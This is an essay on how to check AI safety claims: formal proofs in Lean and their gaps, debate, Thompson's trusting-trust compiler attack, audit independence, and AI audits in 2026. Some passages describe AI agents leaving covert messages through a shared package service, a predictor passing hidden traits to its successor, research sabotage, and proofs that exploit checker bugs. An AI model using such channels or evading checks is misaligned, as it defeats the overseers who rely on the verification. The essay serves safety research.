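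A Lean file alone doesn't show that a manuscript's main theorem is true. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog, recommends first checking whether the Lean statement matches the written one. It gives this attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: no whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n. Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a mistake that weakened the statement could turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

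Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to the post. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that it covered more. Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining theorems would fail his tests, but as of November nobody had run those tests systematically.

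Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof took up tens of thousands of pages. Understanding the Lean statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena Project considers Axiom's success in proving the statement to be by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. Most mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but the proof would not expose a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

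### Translations that don't match

An AI can also write a correct Lean proof from an incorrect argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked for a Lean version, the model returned a correct proof with the right factors. Anyone who assumed that Lean had checked the written argument would have accepted the wrong factorization.

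They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code describes a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

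In certification, the developer can rely on the theorem that Lean checked, but not on the predictor's explanation of it. Engineers who use an intermediate step from the explanation in the next design need a separate proof of that step. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can, in general, guarantee a faithful translation between the explanation and Lean, so people would have to compare the two versions themselves.

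### When the proof attacks the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. An older version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. De Moura says that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after their bug was reported, and that nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier.

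Both kernels failed because the proof put an expression that Lean never inspected into a form that the old nanoda accepted. If the two bugs had affected proofs at random, they would rarely have affected the same proof, but a capable author can search for a proof that triggers both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone explicitly asked it to. Even so, he thought adding more kernels (there are now 36) was not enough, so he wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own soundness.

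Con-leche soon had an important proof to check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude's help, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Their certificate rests on four findings:

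- Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels accepted the exported proof, including con-leche.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product built on the family of models that helped find the proof. An auditor who distrusted Claude could discard his results and rely on other people's runs. The conclusion would still hold because people had written the statement and the checkers without relying on Alpöge's proof, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines.

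Outsiders need to be able to run the check. OpenAI says its model has proved part of another famous problem, on Yang-Mills theory, but it is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it. Until OpenAI releases the proof, other people have to trust the company's claim.

### From a theorem to an agent

Suppose the predictor designs a team of agents and supplies a Lean proof that no agent can send a message to another. To state this in Lean, somebody has to describe the machines, the files and the network, and define what counts as a message. If the description leaves out the package-installation service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, the agents can still leave each other messages even if the theorem is true. A proof shows that a design meets a specification within a model of the world. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but it does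 not supply the specification or the model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper that Bengio co-wrote, makes these parts explicit. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, and the guarantee requires three components:

- A world model describes how the system's environment behaves.
- A safety specification states what the system must or must not bring about.
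- A verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

The model need not be complete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should overestimate what can happen. For the team of agents, a cautious model might assume that anything one agent writes to any shared service can reach all the others. This assumption would cover the package service even if no one had thought of message boards, but it would also make many harmless designs impossible to approve. The model would still miss a channel that doesn't involve a shared service, such as one agent slowing down a machine in a pattern that another can detect.

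The guarantee can be no better than the developer's confidence in the model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of severe harm within the model is at most 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important. If it does, the proof gives no limit, so the overall bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which a better proof could lower only to 5%.

If the predictor supplied the world model, the same gap in its data could affect both the design and the model used to verify it. The definition also allows a distribution over world models, such as the honest posterior P_n. A proof that a design is safe according to P_n would be a considerable achievement, but it would still underestimate every hazard that P_n underestimates. The deletion test would remove the claim that the theorem applies to the real world, though the theorem itself would still hold.

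Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody has models of complicated physical systems, such as the human body, that are accurate enough for strong guarantees. His objection has less force for software, because people wrote the rules that a file system follows. A useful proof could therefore cover which files the agents in the example can open, but not whether their advice will hurt someone.

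Other researchers want learned world models that people can verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic summary of their world model as they learn. A verifier could then reason about the summary, and researchers could measure how far it departs from the detailed model. This would help when the model is too large to read, but if the model is wrong, a faithful summary of it will be wrong too. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

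### Debate

Many safety claims are too vague to formalise, and researchers have proposed checking them through debate. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Each can challenge a single step of the other's argument, and the debate then narrows to that step until the judge can decide it. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. It resembles an interactive proof, except that an opponent chooses which step to check instead of a coin flip.

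That can fail if neither side can find the mistake. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the honest debater knows only that the conclusion is wrong. If it picks a step at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the error. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The honest side can then express doubt without locating the error. They proved that the honest side can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided the conclusion is not too sensitive to small changes in those estimates.

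Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used debate in a sketch of a full safety case, *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025). It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Their argument makes four claims:

- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
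- The agent will not become much less honest during deployment, because training continues.
- The work can tolerate some errors.

Buhl and colleagues present these as open research problems. A debate can give a developer evidence without requiring trust in either debater, because each has a reason to expose the other. But if both debaters are copies of the predictor, they may share a blind spot, and the judge won't hear about a hazard that neither recognises. The claim about tolerating errors is also hard to make for the candidate agent, because one wrong approval could allow severe harm, while a company can survive a few false research results.

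### Thompson's compiler

Checking a successor's design doesn't help if the tool that builds the successor adds something to it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such a tool in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, the long string of bits that a machine runs. Compilers are themselves programs, and programmers often use an old version of a compiler to build the new one. Thompson's attack takes four steps:

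1. He changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. He adds a second change, so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. He compiles this source code, which gives him a corrupted binary.
4. He deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, and anyone can read it. But people will compile it with the corrupted binary, which puts both changes back. Every later compiler built this way will also be corrupted, and reading the source code will not reveal it.

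David A. Wheeler worked out a remedy, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. Suppose a developer suspects a compiler binary, X, and has its supposed source code, S. The developer also needs a different compiler, T, of unrelated origin.

1. Compile S with X. The result should be identical to X, bit for bit. If it isn't, the build may not be repeatable, and the comparison below would mean little.
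2. Compile S with T, and call the result Y. Its bits will differ from those of X, because T translates in its own way. But if T is sound, Y does exactly what S describes.
3. Compile S with Y, and call the result Z.
4. Compare Z with X.

If X has not been tampered with, X and Y both do what S describes. They should produce identical output from the same input, so Z should be identical to X. If X contains Thompson's changes, Z will lack them unless T inserts them too. T can be slow and can have bugs or hidden faults, as long as they don't affect how it compiles S. Wheeler applied the method successfully to the widely used GCC compiler and used it to expose a corrupted Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had published as an example.

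A match shows only that X corresponds to S. If someone has put malicious instructions in S, the binary will match and still contain them, so people also have to read the source code.

### What neural networks lack

A predictor that prepares its successor's training data is in a similar position to Thompson's compiler. It could pass on a false belief or a hidden trait that no reviewer would find in the training program.

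Wheeler's remedy needs readable source code and a build that gives the same bits every time. Developers can make training repeatable, but this takes effort because large runs split their sums across many chips. Computers round after each addition, so changing the order of the additions can change the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, and over billions of steps such differences can produce a different network. Retraining a large model just to check it would also be expensive.

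Perfectly repeatable training would show only that a network came from particular data and a particular program. That would rule out tampering after training, but nobody can work out what a network will answer by reading its training set, the way people can work out what a compiler should do by reading its source code.

A Scientist AI has a partial substitute, since P_n determines what its answers should be. Two teams could train separate networks from the same prior and dataset, using unrelated software, and compare the answers. A large disagreement would show that at least one network's answers differed from P_n. Small disagreements would be normal after any finite amount of training, so the teams would need to decide beforehand how large a difference to investigate.

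The comparison would cover only the questions somebody asks, so it would be weaker than Wheeler's, in which a computer can compare every bit of two binaries. If a hidden fault changed one answer in a million, 10,000 random questions would have only a 1% chance of including an affected one. The comparison would also miss errors that both networks had learned from the same false records.

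## What auditing teaches about judging one's own work

Accountants call the problem of checking one's own work the self-review threat. The international ethics code for accountants lists it as one of five threats to sound judgement. It arises when an auditor has to rely on something that they or their firm produced earlier. In one of the code's examples, an accountant sets up a company's financial systems and then reports on how well they work.

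An accountant in that position is unlikely to report a fault, because the report would embarrass the firm, which might also have to pay for repairs. The people who built the system also presumably thought it was right, so they may still not see the fault. Under the code, the whole firm counts as one reviewer, so handing the audit to a colleague is not enough.

Since the end of 2022, the code has barred firms from selling a listed audit client any service that might create a self-review threat in the audit. The test traces where the results of the service will be used, much like drawing arrows on a certificate. The firm asks whether the results will feed into the accounts and whether its audit team will then rely on them.

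### Enron and the ban that followed

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen also advised on some of the partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and Andersen's auditors then had to judge whether the accounting for those partnerships was acceptable. In November 2001, Enron cut its previously reported profits by nearly $600 million, and filed for bankruptcy the next month.

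A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars a public company's auditor from selling that company eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial information systems. The auditor can still sell the company tax advice if the company's audit committee approves beforehand.

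It is unclear whether the ban improved audits. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared fees from 1995 to 2000 at companies that later had to correct their accounts and at companies that did not. It found no significant link between corrections and fees for systems design or internal audit, both of which Congress later banned. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax work had fewer corrections. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam reported in 2002 that auditors with large non-audit fees were no less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail.

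These studies are weaker evidence against the ban than they seem. Companies chose which services to buy, and well-run companies may have chosen differently from badly run ones. Also, a company corrects its accounts only after somebody finds the error, so any errors that self-review kept hidden would be missing from the data. A better study would assign auditors at random and measure separately whether the accounts were accurate.

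### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules looked strict on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and it could lose its licence for a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

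The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers and the regulator put about half the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
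- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit.

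The figures for all pollutants together, worked out from the researchers' regression estimates, show how much the new system changed:

| | Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | Readings within the limit, according to the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 55.7% | 84.5% |
| New system | 61.5% | 66.9% |

Excess passes in the auditors' reports fell by about 80%, from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have run their filters harder on those days. That would explain part of the gap, but hardly so many readings just under the limit.

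In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when they found one above ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

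### Which part of the reform did what

The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of each one, though some comparisons within the data still help.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. So the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system, or from auditors becoming richer and more scrupulous.

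The bonus for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but did not jump under the old system. Nobody randomised the timing, so something else could have changed then, but the bonus is the obvious explanation.

There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at old-system plants, where the plant still chose and paid them. They may have realised that the colleges could check their work there too. If so, an auditor who expects a check may report more honestly even with a conflict of interest.

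The case for random assignment and central payment rests only on reasoning. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts need each other. Repeat measurements give weak incentives if a reputation for leniency still brings in business, random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the work, and without checks an auditor can take higher pay and report as before. This seems plausible, but confirming it would take a larger experiment. The two-year trial also could not show whether auditors and colleges would eventually start to collude.

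### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

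Some official findings point to the kind of pressure that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a 2012 simulator test, and had called the outcome catastrophic. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew of this, and none of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

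Other findings point to ignorance. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the software moved the tail by mistake, but had not simulated the sensor failure that can cause this. That failure also sets off several alarms at once, which makes the problem harder to recognise. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond quickly and correctly.

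An FAA engineer with no ties to Boeing, working from the same guidance, might well have approved the same analysis. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA the right to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf. This may reduce the pressure on those employees, but it does not correct an assumption the manufacturer and the regulator share.

### Who audits the auditors?

If every auditor needs an auditor, checking never ends. In practice, accounting relies on inspection, liability and physical facts.

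The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But inspection doesn't end the need for oversight, since somebody has to oversee the board too.

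Liability gives auditors a reason to look for faults even when no one is watching them. Under US law, investors who lose money on a new share issue can sue the accountants who certified false accounts, and the accountants then have to prove that they investigated reasonably. This incentive is strong only if the penalty is large and comes soon enough. Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that FTX's accountants faced a fine of only $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange failed. The agencies that gave top ratings to bad packages of loans before the 2008 crash could expect no penalty for about a decade. Liability is also better suited to harms that money can repair, because a developer's insurer cannot compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

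In 1938, investigators uncovered a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, where about $19 million of the $87 million in claimed assets did not exist. The auditors had checked the paperwork for goods in the company's warehouses without going to see them, and said this was accepted practice. The profession then began to require auditors to attend stock counts and to ask a company's customers directly what they owed. An empty warehouse is an anchor in the sense used for the predictor, because it is evidence against the accounts regardless of what anyone has written in them.

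Even a physical check depends on the instrument. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures. If the procedure for airborne particles had given readings 30% too low, an honest auditor and an honest college would both have passed a plant that was 40% over the limit.

### Incentives and ignorance

The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure pollution, and the reform gave them a reason to do it and report the result. LawZero's consequence-invariant training has a similar aim to the flat fee, which meant an auditor's pay no longer depended on whether the plant liked the report. What happens after the predictor answers never affects its training. If that training works, the predictor's remaining faults are mostly ones that better incentives cannot fix.

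Suppose the 0.1% estimate for the candidate agent is an honest error, made because the predictor's data contain no example of the relevant hazard. The estimate would still be 0.1% if the developer had an outside body choose the predictor and pay for its computing time from a central fund. The colleges' visits are the part of the reform that carries over best, because a repeat measurement can expose an error whatever its cause. But the colleges could measure emissions directly by putting a probe in a chimney, and nobody can yet directly measure the harm a new agent will cause next year.

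Even if the predictor has no incentives, the developer still does. Before the 2008 crash, as Scholl describes it, a bank that could not get a top rating from one agency would go to a more compliant one. A developer could do the same with honest predictors. Suppose it has ten versions, each with a 10% chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous design, and their errors are independent. If the developer asks all ten and puts the most favourable answer in the certificate, it will get an approval 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). If an outsider picks one version at random beforehand, the chance of approval is 10%. Versions of the same model share many errors, so the real difference between these chances would be smaller, but random assignment can help even when every auditor is honest. An outsider could also require the developer to disclose every answer.

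### AI auditing in late 2026

Bengio himself objects to AI companies judging their own products. In a Berlin lecture on 6 November, covered in Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026), he contrasted AI with aviation, construction and pharmaceuticals. Companies in those industries have to demonstrate safety to independent evaluators, whereas AI companies still do much of the evaluation of their own systems. (Aviation has not always met this standard, as the 737 MAX shows.) *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a January paper that Bengio co-wrote, argues for rigorous third-party assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices. Companies accept at least part of the argument. OpenAI, for example, describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation".

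According to Charnock and colleagues, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its rules, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Plants also hired their own auditors under Gujarat's old system. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would instead create a state register where AI auditors would enrol and the public could report misconduct by them. A register can help exclude bad auditors, but only if somebody finds out that their work was bad.

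The White House accord of September is voluntary. It calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The proposed FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties and OpenAI's support, would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists open questions for the next Congress, including who would license and pay the auditors. Bogen, who works on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, adds that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The results from Gujarat support her point, since plants there cleaned up mainly where the regulator imposed penalties.

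The proposal for embedded evaluators would give the most access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and that a company explain every refusal. The company could redact sensitive details from the evaluators' report, but not findings it merely dislikes. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board of directors or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues also list unannounced assessments as an option. These worked well for the colleges in Gujarat and would give a company less time to prepare.

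OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but critics soon objected that the terms fell short of his promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which staff they speak to. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

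Relations between staff and evaluators were already tense. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

The agreements protect some of the assessors' independence. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know that evidence is missing.

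Goodfire's role comes closer to a self-review threat. Its researchers will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models during training, which could reveal things that no behavioural test would. They will also help debug the models and improve their alignment, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for their work is OpenAI's own researchers. This engineering is useful, but if Goodfire later had to judge whether the repaired model was safe, it would be judging its own repairs, like an accountant auditing a system they installed.

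None of these arrangements settles whether an auditor may use the audited model as a tool. The Illinois requirement to retain a third party and the accord's phrase about an external auditor both concern the organisation that does the audit, so an independent organisation could meet either description and still use the developer's model to read the logs. A register of auditors wouldn't prevent this. Embedding evaluators in the company might encourage it, because the company's best model is readily available and the company would rather not send its logs elsewhere.

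Auditors will be tempted to use a model to investigate itself, because the records are too long for people to read. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators who relied on AI agents after the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A careful reader can sometimes catch those faults, but would not see the blind spots that agents running on the model under investigation might share with it.

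Section 201 suggests that a model being audited, and any model built from it, should not grade the evidence in that audit. The model could still help with the search, provided people reread a random sample of the records it set aside and the audit report names every model the auditors used. For a Scientist AI, the rule would also have to cover a second network trained on the same data and prior, even if another company trained it.
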